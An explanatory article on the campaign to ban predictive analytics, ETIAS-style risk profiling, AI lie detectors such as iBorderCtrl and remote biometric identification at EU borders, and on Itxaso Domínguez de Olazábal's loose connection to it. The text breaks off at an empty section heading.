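# Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal and the call to ban predictive and surveillance AI at EU borders

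## Who is Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, and which bans are at issue?

Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal is a policy advisor at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network of organisations that defend rights and freedoms online. She joined from 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, where she was EU advocacy officer. EDRi helped lead a campaign for the European Union to ban four uses of artificial intelligence (AI) on "people on the move", the campaigners' term for migrants, asylum seekers and refugees, whatever their legal status. The first is authorities' use of predictive analytics to forecast where, when and in what numbers people will migrate, in order to stop them. The second is automated risk assessment and profiling, which rates or flags individuals as possible threats. The other two are emotion recognition, including AI "lie detectors", and remote biometric identification,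 which identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by matching faces or other bodily features against a database.

No known article, interview or talk by Domínguez de Olazábal sets out these four bans, and other people led the campaign. She is connected to it through the two organisations she has worked for.

The campaigners wanted lawmakers to write the bans into the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 and the European Parliament adopted it in March 2024. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk, defined as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The Act allows high-risk systems on conditions. Annex III lists many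 of these systems, covering hiring, schooling, public benefits, policing, the courts, migration, asylum and border control. Afef Abrougui's position paper for 7amleh, *The European Union's AI Act and its Implications for Palestinian Digital Rights*, sets out the conditions. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, control the quality of its data, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The user must assign competent staff to that oversight and report serious incidents, and a public authority must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. Most other uses of AI carry light duties or none. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, for example, must disclose that it is one.

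### Her work at 7amleh and EDRi

Her writing for 7amleh dealt with a different law, the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal content. In *The Digital Services Act and Palestinian Digital Rights*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2023) argued that the Commission was pressing platforms to remove posts quickly. Platforms responded with "imperfect and opaque algorithmic tools", she wrote, and lawful posts by Palestinian journalists and human rights advocates disappeared as a result. She followed it in April 2024 with a 7amleh position paper on the same law, *Palestinian Digital Rights and the Extraterritorial Impact* (2024). By July 2024 she had moved to EDRi.

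Her work at EDRi is mostly on commercial subjects. According to EDRi's *Our Team*, she specialises in data protection and privacy, especially the harms of online tracking, and also works on digital trade agreements and consumer law, including the planned Digital Fairness Act and manipulative design. EDPS's *Itxaso Dominguez*, a biography from the EU's data protection supervisor, also lists state surveillance among her subjects. She previously worked in the European Parliament and at the EU's delegation to Egypt. She teaches international relations and geopolitics at three universities in France and Spain. Her colleague Chloé Berthélémy handles migration at EDRi, while Aljosa Ajanovic Andelic covers the effect of technology on the rights of migrants and asylum seekers, and Blue Duangdjai Tiyavorabun covers AI.

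She has commented on AI, most fully in her criticism of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the EU's data protection rules and the AI Act. In *The EU's Digital Omnibus Must Be Rejected by Lawmakers. Here is Why*, published on 3 December 2025, she objected to a change to the General Data Protection Regulation's (GDPR) restriction on significant decisions based solely on automated processing. She wrote that the package would turn a prohibition with exceptions into an authorisation with conditions, a distinction very close to the one in the AI Act between prohibited practices and high-risk systems. She also warned of "more profiling based on race, health, religion or sexuality" if companies could keep sensitive data in their AI systems. Her examples of automated decisions were about credit, jobs, insurance and public services, and she did not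 mention borders.

They do not come up in her interview of 10 March 2026 with The Paypers, a payments industry publication, either. A provider whose system falls under Annex III can avoid the high-risk duties by declaring that the system poses no significant risk, provided it registers the exemption publicly. In *The Digital Omnibus and the stability of Europe's data governance framework* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal criticised the Commission's plan to drop the registration, because outsiders could no longer see which providers had exempted themselves. Annex III also covers border systems, but she was addressing payments companies and discussed only credit scoring, fraud detection and biometric systems in payments.

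Her talks and blog posts follow the same pattern. A conference speaker page, *Itxaso Domínguez*, lists her on five panels in June 2024 and May 2025, including sessions on AI and data protection law, international data transfers and how to assess AI's impact on fundamental rights. She was in the audience for a June 2024 session on the personal data of migrants, travellers and patients. EDRi files her posts under two versions of her name, on the pages *Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal* and *Itxaso Domínguez*. The titles of the ten posts listed there concern the GDPR, communications privacy, Meta's paid privacy option, terrorist content online, digital trade and data transfers to the United States, and none concerns borders.

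She may well support the four bans, though this is a guess. Her employer helped to draft them, and her academic research is close to the campaigners' way of arguing. She studies what EDRi calls tech colonialism and racial capitalism, partly with a focus on the Mediterranean.

### The 7amleh paper on the AI Act

Abrougui's paper, which 7amleh published in July 2024, comes closer than any other document to linking her with AI at borders. Abrougui did desk research and legal analysis, then interviewed two experts to consolidate the findings and recommendations. They were Domínguez de Olazábal, by then at EDRi, and Meredith Veit of the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Abrougui attributes no specific statement to either. Domínguez de Olazábal's name appears once more, in a footnote to her own April paper.

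Much of the paper is about exports. Abrougui argues that the Act's limited scope lets European companies sell abroad, including to Israel, systems that they could not lawfully sell at home. A shorter section on migration covers lie detectors that analyse facial movements, dialect recognition meant to check where asylum applicants come from, facial recognition, and automated assessment of security, migration and health risks. Abrougui objects that the Act classes these systems as high-risk but permits them, and that migration authorities do not have to register theirs in the public database. The issue has practical importance for 7amleh because nearly 11,600 Palestinians applied for asylum in the EU in 2023, about two-thirds more than in 2022.

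The recommendations, however, are based on the Act as it stood. Abrougui asks migration authorities to disclose which data feed their systems, including any social media posts, and asks public bodies to consult affected communities and audit their training data. The omission of the four bans is understandable, since Parliament had adopted the Act four months earlier and the time for amendments had passed. The paper shows that 7amleh still counted Domínguez de Olazábal as an expert on EU policy after she left, but not what she told Abrougui.

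### How the campaign formed

The campaign is older than her time at EDRi. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with #ProtectNotSurveil coalition*, Sarah Chander, a former EDRi campaigner who now directs the Equinox Initiative for Racial Justice, dates its start to 2020, when EDRi was gathering civil society groups that wanted to influence the AI Act. The Commission had not yet released its proposal. Some of the groups formed a working group on AI and migration, which built on Petra Molnar's research in *Technological Testing Grounds*. Its members analysed known cases of harm, drafted joint amendments and lobbied together. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now, another digital rights organisation, recalls that the working group still met only ad hoc at the end of 2021. Rodelli also recalls resistance from EU policymakers and some digital rights campaigners, who held that migration was not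 a digital rights issue.

EDRi's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* (2022), a joint statement published that December, set out the group's demands. Four organisations drafted it: Access Now, EDRi, the Platform for International Cooperation on Undocumented Migrants (PICUM) and the Refugee Law Lab at York University. It lists 165 organisations, a couple of them twice, and 30 individuals as signatories. They include EDRi, but not 7amleh or Domínguez de Olazábal.

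The same four organisations led the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, which launched its website on 9 February 2023, while two committees of the European Parliament were negotiating over what the Act should ban. Access Now's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move* announced the launch and repeated the four demands. In April, Chander, then still at EDRi, and Alyna Smith of PICUM objected in a Euronews op-ed (2023) that Parliament's negotiators were ready to ban some facial recognition and some crime prediction but were not going as far on migration. Domínguez de Olazábal was working for 7amleh in November 2023, so EDRi's part in drafting and launching the demands is not evidence that she was involved.

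She also does not appear among the people who later steered the coalition. At the time of the European AI & Society Fund interview, after the EU's 2024 migration reform, the core group consisted of Berthélémy, Chander, Rodelli and Smith. 7amleh is not among the members the fund lists. The coalition remained active after the negotiations on the Act ended. In September 2025, EDRi and five other members contributed to its *ProtectNotSurveil response to European Commission consultation expanding Frontex mandate* (2025), which concerns the powers of Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency.

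### The four demands

The wording changed a little between the joint statement and the launch two months later.

| EDRi and co-drafters, December 2022 | Access Now, February 2023 |
|---|---|
| "Predictive analytic systems when used to interdict, curtail and prevent migration" | "Predictive analytics systems used for preventing migration" |
| "Automated risk assessments and profiling systems" | The same words |
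| "Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems" | "Lie-detectors" and all technology that claims to infer emotions |
| Remote biometric identification "at the borders and in and around detention facilities" | The same, with "border" in the singular |

The only real change is in the third row. The February list no longer includes biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by bodily features, and lie detectors now come first.

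The joint statement opposes forecasting "irregular migration" out of concern that authorities would use the predictions to stop people on their way, often with the help of non-EU countries that act as gatekeepers. People would then be unable to seek asylum and might face refoulement, the return of a person to a place where they are in danger. The statement also objects to risk assessment software that uses factors outside a person's control, or inferences about their personal characteristics, to judge whether they are likely to break the law or threaten security. It calls lie detectors pseudo-scientific and groups them with behavioural analytics, which pick out "suspicious" people by how they look. It also opposes using facial recognition to scan whole border areas as a deterrent.

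EDRi and its co-drafters asked for a ban on only some uses of AI at borders. In the same statement, they asked for mobile fingerprint scanners, surveillance drones and thermal cameras to count as high-risk, along with forecasting tools used in migration and asylum more generally, for instance to plan reception places. So the first ban depends on what a forecast is used for. The same prediction of arrivals could help one agency prepare beds and another intercept boats, and the drafters did not explain how a regulator would separate the two uses.

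### Why a ban and not a high-risk label

The Commission's proposal already classed a number of migration systems as high-risk. The campaigners wanted stricter treatment for four uses, arguing that the risks "will never be fixed by technical means or procedural safeguards". The high-risk duties consist more or less of such measures: better data, documentation, and a trained person who checks the output.

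The campaigners object to forecasting, and to facial recognition used to scan border areas, because authorities would use the output to stop people before they can ask for asylum. A more accurate system would only make that easier. Their complaint about lie detectors is that the technology does not work. If they are right, paperwork and supervision would not make the results meaningful.

The claim needs the most support for risk assessment. The drafters call such systems "inherently discriminatory", and Rodelli used the same phrase at the launch, but neither text contains an argument that a system with better data and serious human review would still discriminate. Someone who attributes the discrimination to poor data or careless use could share all the campaigners' worries and still prefer the high-risk group to a ban. In the interview with the European AI & Society Fund, Chander answers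 that technology in migration control cannot be separated from racism in the policy it serves, and that talk of neutrality and "technical fixes" obscures this. On that view, the objection is to the border policy at least as much as to the software, and whether readers find it persuasive will depend on what they think of the policy.

Complaints and explanations help only people who can use them, and EDRi and its co-drafters describe an "overwhelming imbalance of power" between the authorities that deploy these systems and the people subject to them. They gave this as a reason for stronger rights of redress, but it also supports a ban. If a coastguard outside the EU turns a boat back because of a forecast, the people on board may never learn about the forecast and so have no chance to complain about it.

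## Why ban forecasting of migration and risk scoring of travellers?

The bans on predictive analytics and automated risk assessment would cover different kinds of software. Forecasting migration does not require anyone's name, while a risk assessment starts with details about one person.

### From data to forecast

Forecasters start with records of past movements, such as monthly asylum applications by nationality or arrivals by route. They add signals that may change before people set out or while they are on the way, such as counts of violent incidents, food prices, social media posts, and satellite images of failed harvests or growing camps. They then fit a model, which weights each signal by how closely it tracked later arrivals, and test it on months left out of the fitting. The model produces an estimate, ideally with a range, such as 2,000 to 5,000 arrivals on an island next month.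 Such models tend to do worst with sudden events, such as the outbreak of a war, because the past data contain few similar cases.

The last step is to act on the estimate, whether by finding beds and interpreters or by moving patrol boats.

ITFLOWS, a research project that received about €5 million from the EU, turned its forecasts into a working application, the EUMigraTool. *Deliverable 6.2*, one of the project's technical reports, dates the first release to February 2022, and 17 non-governmental organisations (NGOs) working with migrants in Spain, Italy and Greece tested the tool. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the tool's intended users as first-line practitioners, reception organisations and municipalities, who were to receive forecasts of arrivals and warnings of possible tension between migrants and EU citizens.

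Zach Campbell and Lorenzo D'Agostino describe some of the project's inputs in *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* (2022), an investigation for the French news organisation Disclose. The Italian branches of the Red Cross and Oxfam helped supply material from interviews with Nigerian, Malian, Eritrean and Sudanese refugees. Frontex supplied data from its own work. The project could also monitor Twitter to study public opinion in European countries.

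Frontex was not a named user. The Italian Red Cross told Disclose that the grant agreement listed the agency only as a source of open data. But the Red Cross expected the Italian authorities to use the information to analyse migration routes and people's reasons for travelling, so the intended users went beyond aid workers and town halls. And according to *Developing AI predictive migration tools to enhance humanitarian support* (2024), a paper on the project's results, the tool's reports are open-access and help to inform policymakers. A border agency could therefore read them without an account.

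Members of the project's own ethics board warned in internal reports in 2021 that governments could use the data to create "ghettos of migrants" or to identify and punish people for irregular entry. ITFLOWS replied that the reports were drafts and not meant for publication. Its coordinator, Cristina Blasi Casagran, insisted that nobody would misuse the software. Alexandra Xanthaki, a member of the ethics board, complained at an online symposium in September 2021 that the technical staff seemed to be ignoring six months of work on human rights.

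### The asylum agency's social media reports

A regulator had already intervened over similar information before ITFLOWS began, though that case involved no forecasting model. From 2017 the European Asylum Support Office (EASO), the EU's asylum agency, monitored social media for posts about asylum and migration routes. Staff searched for keywords in languages including Arabic, Tigrinya, Hausa and Kurdish, read the posts and wrote reports on what they found. They sent these to national authorities, the Commission and the UN refugee agency, as well as to Frontex, Europol and Interpol.

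In EDPS's *Formal consultation on EASO's social media monitoring reports* (2019), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, then the EU's assistant data protection supervisor, concluded that EASO had no legal basis for its social media monitoring and imposed a temporary ban. EASO (2019) dated the ban to 30 September. EASO had cited its power to analyse data on any "sudden arrival of large numbers" of people. Wiewiórowski answered that long-term monitoring was a different activity, and that collecting information on smuggling and trafficking was outside the agency's mandate.

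He also had substantive objections. People posted information to help others travel, and EASO turned it into reports that helped governments control that travel. EASO said the reports contained no personal data, but a sample it handed over included email addresses and a phone number. Even a report without personal data could cause what Wiewiórowski called group discrimination. Predicting how Eritreans will move, for example, can put Eritreans in general at risk, and no individual can prevent that by controlling their own data. This applies directly to forecasting, because a model that uses only totals may raise few issues under data protection law and still affect everyone in the group.

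Still, the case gives only limited support to a ban. Wiewiórowski stopped the monitoring because the law did not authorise it, and he suggested that lawmakers authorise it explicitly, with safeguards.

### Do forecasts help authorities stop people?

Sarah Fathallah gives the fullest version of the interdiction argument in *The EU AI Act and the violent logics of border AI* (2026). Fathallah argues that forecasts could let authorities send patrols to routes that people have not yet taken, or deter people before they leave. Fathallah adds that predictive systems facilitate pushbacks, in which authorities force people back across a border without examining their case or letting them seek asylum.

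Part of this chain is documented. Border bodies want such information, and they have received information gathered by an asylum agency. Disclose reported that Frontex followed ITFLOWS closely and in 2021 listed it among the EU-funded research with the most operational and innovative "potential". According to a news report quoted in Statewatch's *Data watchdog raps EU asylum body for snooping*, EASO's monitoring reports reached Frontex and national authorities, and the asylum agency claimed that they had helped to detect migrants on their way to Europe.

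Neither Fathallah nor Access Now names an operation in which a patrol moved because of a forecast and then stopped people from claiming asylum, so the link from a forecast to a particular interception is an inference. Access Now's *The EU AI Act* argues that predictive systems "may encourage or facilitate" efforts to halt people's movement, but it attributes the violence and pushbacks it mentions to more border operations in general.

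The lack of a documented case is only modest evidence that forecasts are harmless, since border agencies rarely explain in public why they put a ship where they did. Crews use radar, drones and aircraft to locate boats, and a monthly estimate of arrivals can't help them do that. It could influence earlier and larger decisions, such as where to base ships or which neighbouring government to pay for more patrols. That danger seems more plausible, though it would be very hard to link such a decision to any one person's failed journey.

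Supporters of forecasting argue that towns and aid organisations need warning too. When reception centres have too few beds, asylum seekers suffer much of the harm. Casagran told Disclose that ITFLOWS should lead to a "better allocation of the resources" for people who arrive. Reliable estimates might also help EU countries share responsibility for them. The argument has force, but Alexander Kjærum, an analyst at the Danish Refugee Council who sat on the project's users board, saw a big risk that governments would use the information to "throw up more barbed wire".

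The campaigners tried to allow humanitarian forecasting by banning only forecasting used for interdiction. Kilpatrick and Jones (2022) recommended the same limit in *A clear and present danger*, a briefing written to accompany the campaign's draft amendments. Under such a rule, a city could still forecast how many beds it will need, but a coastguard could not buy a system meant to help it turn boats back.

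The limit would be easiest to enforce when an authority buys software and has to write down what it wants it for. Reuse would be much harder to police, because if a reception agency publishes its forecast and a border agency reads it, nobody has built or bought a prohibited system. Rules on who may receive a forecast, and in how much detail, would probably do more to prevent this.

Some critics consider even such limits inadequate. The signatories of the open letter in Statewatch's *Using AI tools to predict migration flows* accept that the EUMigraTool's developers meant it only for humanitarian use by NGOs and municipalities, but object that the project helps build the infrastructure for predictive migration technology and does too little to stop state authorities and EU agencies from exploiting it. They conclude that the risks "cannot be mitigated" and that the work should stop. This goes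 further than a ban on interdiction, because it would end a humanitarian tool over what others might do with it. Whether that is justified depends on how likely such reuse is. So far there is evidence of interest from Frontex, but none that the tool has been used in an operation.

### How ETIAS would flag a traveller

The main EU example of automated risk assessment is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). Citizens of almost 60 countries need no visa for a short stay, but they will have to apply online for ETIAS authorisation and pay €20 before travelling to any of 30 European countries. ETIAS will not screen people who need a visa, but in 2021 EU lawmakers also approved a profiling algorithm for visa applications.

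ETIAS is not yet running. It was due to start in the last quarter of 2026, but the launch was postponed again, this time indefinitely, according to Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026). Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) reported in October that there was still no launch date. There are therefore no results showing whom its rules would flag or how often they would be wrong.

*Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018), the law that created ETIAS, provides for several automatic checks. The central system compares each application with police and migration databases and with a watchlist of people linked to terrorism or other serious crime, and checks whether the applicant answered yes to any background questions. It also applies screening rules, which the chapter on *The ETIAS Screening Rules and the ETIAS Watchlist* calls "an algorithm enabling profiling". They are the only check that can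 flag people merely because they resemble a group.

To make the rules, the Commission first defines security, illegal immigration and epidemic risks, using evidence such as unusually high rates of overstaying or refusal of entry in a group of travellers. It must review the specific risks at least every six months. The ETIAS Central Unit, which Frontex hosts, then turns them into indicators that combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and type of job. An invented example is men aged 20 to 30 from a certain city who have only primary education. The system looks for a match with these indicators and does not calculate a score.

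If none of the checks produces a match, the system issues the authorisation automatically. If one does, staff at the Central Unit have 12 hours to verify that the application corresponds to the indicator or database entry. They delete false matches and pass the others to officials in one of the participating countries. If the match came only from a risk indicator, this is usually the country the applicant plans to visit first. Those officials may ask for more documents, which the applicant must send within 10 days, and as a last resort may invite the applicant to an interview. They must assess each case individually and record the reasons for their decision, and the law forbids them to decide automatically on the basis of a risk indicator. Anyone they refuse can appeal.

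### Could neutral rules still discriminate?

The ETIAS law forbids indicators based on information that reveals race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinion and several other traits. It also forbids indicators based solely on sex or age, but has no such ban for nationality. These bans rule out the most obvious direct discrimination, but could still leave room for indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage without a good enough justification. The law permits indicators based on city of residence, education and job, and a combination of these could single out members of an ethnic minority almost as well as a question about ethnicity.

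The data could make this worse. If border guards have refused entry to one group more readily than to others, that group's refusal rate will be high for reasons that have little to do with its members' conduct. The Commission may treat that rate as evidence of risk. Officials then examine the group's applications more closely and refuse more of them, and the law lets the Commission use those refusals as evidence too.

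A defender of ETIAS could reply that some differences in overstaying are real, and that immigration law already distinguishes between nationalities, most plainly in visa requirements. That is a fair answer to the claim that any use of nationality is unlawful, but it does not justify an indicator that mostly reproduces earlier prejudice. Outsiders could hardly tell such an indicator from one that reflects real differences without seeing the indicators and the results.

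Access Now believes the bias cannot be fixed and cites an algorithm that the UK Home Office used to sort visa applications. The Home Office suspended it in 2020 after critics accused it of entrenching racism. The example shows that the problem is real, but not that every such system must have it.

Errors are a separate problem, and a severe one when real threats are rare. Suppose a million people apply, 1,000 of them pose a real threat, and the indicators flag 90% of those 1,000 and 5% of everyone else. Officials would receive 900 justified flags and 49,950 unjustified ones. The numbers are invented, but unjustified flags will outnumber justified ones whenever the threat is rare and the indicators are broad. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2021), therefore asked for indicators that would minimise the number of innocent people wrongly identified.

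It is unclear whether a ban in the AI Act would cover the screening rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI broadly enough to include software that uses reasoning or modelling, and Access Now counted ETIAS's risk assessments as AI. The adopted Act requires that a system infer from its input how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written solely by people. If officials write an indicator after reading a table of overstaying rates, software that only compares applications with it probably falls outside the definition. If they use machine learning to find the indicator, the case for calling the system AI is much stronger. This difference should matter little to a campaigner who objects to profiling, but it could determine whether a ban on AI systems applies.

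### Self-learning systems and human review

The EU Court of Justice ruled on similar profiling in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) on 21 June 2022. The case concerned a 2016 directive under which police units receive airlines' passenger data and compare them with "pre-determined criteria" to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Court held that this wording rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, including the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review". The Court added that, because such technology is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which would make the decision difficult to challenge.

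The Court did not forbid profiling as such and left the directive in force, as EDRi complained in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). It required that the criteria avoid direct and indirect discrimination, that authorities consider evidence for and against a passenger, and that they keep false matches to a minimum. The Court may not have excluded all machine learning either, since a model that people train, check and then freeze does not rewrite its own criteria. Another legal commentary, on Verfassungsblog (2023), calls the exact scope of the prohibition debatable. The judgment supports the campaigners' case against self-learning systems and opacity, but offers much less support for a ban on all automated risk assessment. It also interprets the passenger data directive, not the ETIAS law, though courts may well find its reasoning relevant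 to both.

Authorities can answer that a human being makes the final decision, as the law requires for refusals under ETIAS. That review can correct a wrong flag, but it doesn't make the choice of whom to examine fair, because people review only the applications that the system has flagged. Suppose the indicators flag 10% of one group and 1% of another, the two groups pose the same risk, and officials refuse one in twenty flagged applicants from each. The first group then has ten times the refusal rate of the second, even if the officials treat every file they review alike.

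Reviewers have prejudices too. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), the legal scholar Janneke Gerards doubts that human profiling would produce fewer errors or be more transparent than an algorithm's prediction. Gerards puts more trust in the Court's procedural demands, such as documented criteria that courts and supervisory authorities can inspect, and would have liked the Court to require checks for discriminatory output too. Because reviewers can be prejudiced, the authorities cannot rely on the official at the end of the process to remove discrimination. Campaigners also have to consider that after a ban, officials would still choose whom to question and might record less about their reasons.

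## Why ban AI lie detectors and remote biometric identification at borders?

ETIAS relies on what travellers type into a form. The other two proposed bans concern software that analyses people's faces, either to judge whether they are lying or to identify them.

### The iBorderCtrl experiment

The EU's best-known attempt at an automated lie detector for borders was iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from September 2016 to August 2019. *iBorderCtrl*, a profile by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, puts the budget at about €4.5 million, all from the EU. European Dynamics, an IT company, led the project. Its partners included Manchester Metropolitan University, Leibniz University Hannover, the Hungarian police, the Latvian and Polish border guards and several technology firms. The consortium wanted to speed up checks on non-EU citizens at land borders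 by doing part of the work before the journey.

The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes the procedure. Travellers used their own computer to upload a picture of their passport and answer questions from an animated man in uniform while their webcam filmed them. They then received a QR code to show at the border, where a guard scanned it, took their fingerprints, compared their face with the passport and saw their truthfulness score out of 100. The more answers the system classed as false, the higher the traveller's risk category.

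The lie detector was a version of Silent Talker, which researchers in Manchester had been developing since the early 2000s. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes how the software finds the head and eyes in each video frame and records small movements, such as an eye going from open to half closed. It condenses each second of video into 38 values. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from labelled examples, then rates that second between -1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). An answer counts as deceptive if its average rating is +0.05 or more, truthful if it is -0.05 or less, and unknown if it falls in between.

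In the developers' test, 32 volunteers packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions presented with a still picture of a border guard, while a hidden operator chose when to play each question. Fifteen volunteers used their real identities and packed harmless items. The other 17 received false identities, and an accomplice of the researchers put pretend contraband in their luggage, such as soap powder as drugs or a test tube as a container of infectious disease.

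The researchers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one deceptive and one truthful. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs. On average, the network was right 73.66% of the time for deceptive participants and 75.55% for truthful ones. Individual results ranged from 10% to 100%, and five of the 18 were no better than a coin toss. A rough calculation from the nine results for deceptive participants gives a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be below 50%. O'Shea and colleagues also report accuracy of about 97% in another test, but the network had trained on other video of the same people. At a border, it would mostly assess people it had not trained on, so only the lower figures are relevant.

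Accounts of the pilot tests conflict. *AI-controlled checks to boost security* (2019), a CORDIS notice, announced six months of trials at four land crossings in Greece, Latvia and Hungary. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's official summary, mentions "extensive piloting tests" in the three countries and calls some results "very interesting and promising". But according to the European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020), a written answer from that March, the project had reported that only its own staff took part, and it had never planned to pilot a working system.

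That is hard to reconcile with the experience of The Intercept's reporter, who was not a member of staff and took the interview before crossing from Serbia to Hungary in 2019. She answered every question honestly, but the system classed four of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian policeman told her that the result suggested further checks, though nobody carried them out. She saw her results only after filing a data access request. Her case alone can't establish the system's error rate.

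The pilots might have supplied the missing evidence on accuracy, but more than five years after the project ended, AlgorithmWatch still could not obtain their results. *iBorderCtrl*, a briefing by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, adds that the EU's home affairs commissioner had to admit the project had not even evaluated how many people the tool classed as liars, how often it was wrong or whether it was wrong more often for some groups.

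### The court case over the documents

Breyer had asked the EU's Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, for the project's ethics reports, legal assessments and other papers. The agency released some in January 2019 and withheld the rest, and Breyer sued in March.

On 15 December 2021 the EU's General Court partly annulled the refusal (case T-158/19). The court found that the agency had not fully examined the request for documents on the project's authorisation and had disclosed too little about how the project was run. According to Breyer, the public gained access to passages about the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. Information about iBorderCtrl's own tool, including false positives and the risk of discrimination, stayed secret to protect the partners' commercial interests.

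Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023 (C-135/22 P). The law firm De Bandt summarises the reasoning in *Breyer Case*. The Court accepted that the public can have a genuine interest in documents from an EU-funded project, but held that public funding alone does not outweigh the reasons for secrecy. It also corrected the General Court on two points, though neither changed the outcome. The General Court had held that the public interest was protected partly because EU institutions and member states could request information about the project's results. The Court of Justice answered that they must keep this information confidential, so their access is no substitute for the public's. The General Court had also relied on the partners' duty to respect fundamental rights, but the Court of Justice held that this duty creates no presumption that they did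 respect them.

Breyer therefore won access to more than the agency had offered, but not to the information that would have settled the dispute over accuracy. Outsiders still have almost no evidence of accuracy except the test with 32 volunteers.

### Can a face show that someone is lying?

Silent Talker's developers assume that lying causes stress, mental effort or even delight, and that these leave traces in a person's movements. Some liars plausibly do react this way, but honest people also become nervous when an official questions them. In a 2024 review that AlgorithmWatch quotes, Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer conclude that no known behaviour reliably separates liars from people telling the truth. *Unobtrusive deception detection*, a book chapter by researchers who work on such tools, also states that liars show no universal behaviour or physiological signals.

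Psychologists have not found a single telltale sign of lying, but James O'Shea, who took over Silent Talker's development, does not think this matters. "We let the AI figure it out," he told MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020). The network looks for combinations of movements too complex for a person to notice, so a pattern could still exist. Minkin and Brandner (2024) accept part of this argument in *Borderline decisions?*, saying that a tool based on a disputed theory could still be justified if it separated lies from truth accurately enough.

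AI lie detectors have poor accuracy, though better than chance. Minkin and Brandner cite an average of 54% for untrained people and 76.7% for a group of trained parole officers, slightly above Silent Talker's roughly 75%. These results come from different tests, so they do not show that parole officers would beat the software on the same interviews. In later laboratory work, *Deception Detection Using Multimodal Machine Learning* (2025) reports a best result of 71%, which required facial and speech data from both people in a conversation. Scimex's *AI best suited to catch liars*, a press release about a review of 98 machine-learning papers, is more favourable to AI, but outperforming unaided people who score 54% is a low standard.

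Laboratory results are also unlikely to carry over to a border. Volunteers hiding soap powder risk nothing, but a traveller who fears being sent back may look terrified while telling the truth. The developers classed ten of the 32 volunteers as Asian or Arabic and, according to MIT Technology Review, none were Black. Janet Rothwell, who built the first version, told the magazine that it failed completely when people wore glasses. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little training data and expect a larger, more varied sample to improve the results. It might, but someone would first have to establish who was lying at a real border, which officials often never find out.

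If few travellers lie, even a lie detector that is 75% accurate would produce mostly false alarms, just as broad ETIAS indicators would. Suppose 1,000,000 travellers take the interview, 1,000 of them lie, and the tool is right 75% of the time for liars and honest people alike. It would correctly flag 750 liars and wrongly flag 249,750 honest travellers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 liars | 750 | 250 |
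| 999,000 honest travellers | 249,750 | 749,250 |

Only about 0.3% of the flagged travellers are lying. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) made the same calculation in *The politics of deceptive borders*, using the developers' own figures. If 5% of travellers lied, about 14% of those flagged would be liars. For half the flags to be correct, about one in four travellers would have to be lying.

If the 75% figure holds in practice, interviewing the people the tool flags would find liars three times as often as interviewing people at random, which would find one liar per 1,000 interviews. But guards would have to question a quarter of a million honest people, even though the project was supposed to shorten queues, and 250 liars would pass with scores suggesting they were honest.

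### Would it be acceptable if it worked?

The second objection applies even to a perfect lie detector. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe a chain of assumptions in which facial movements are taken as a sign of anxiety, anxiety as a sign of lying, and lying as a sign of guilt or risk. Perfect detection would not justify the last step. A refugee might lie about their route to protect a relative, or because a smuggler told them to, and still face persecution at home. An official who detected the lie would learn little about whether the refugee needed protection.

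AI lie detectors also raise the question of what a state may demand of travellers. At a passport check, travellers show a document, whereas an AI lie detector is used to search their involuntary movements for something they have chosen not to disclose. Vera Wilde, who helped start a campaign against iBorderCtrl, compared it in MIT Technology Review with a criminal case, where a suspect can be made to give hair or blood but keeps the right to remain silent. The comparison is imperfect because travellers don't have a general right to refuse a border guard's questions. But it does explain why a more accurate machine could seem worse to its critics, since people would be less able to withhold information.

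The project responded on its website to concerns about dignity and discrimination by saying that such problems "cannot occur" because the test was voluntary. That may be an adequate answer for a pilot, but consent would mean little if refusing the interview led to a longer check or made a guard suspicious, especially for someone seeking asylum. *Borders migrants and failed humanitarism*, an article from Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance, argues similarly that people who depend on aid can rarely refuse to give biometric data.

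A reasonable argument against a ban is that a lie detector that worked could protect honest applicants from a guard's hunch. Guards already judge people by their manner, and they may do no better than the untrained people in the studies. People who object only to bad science would have to accept such a machine. The campaigners' charge that the technology is "pseudo-scientific" is therefore a good reason to ban present systems, but justifying a permanent ban also requires the objection about intrusion.

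### "Only research", and a guard decides

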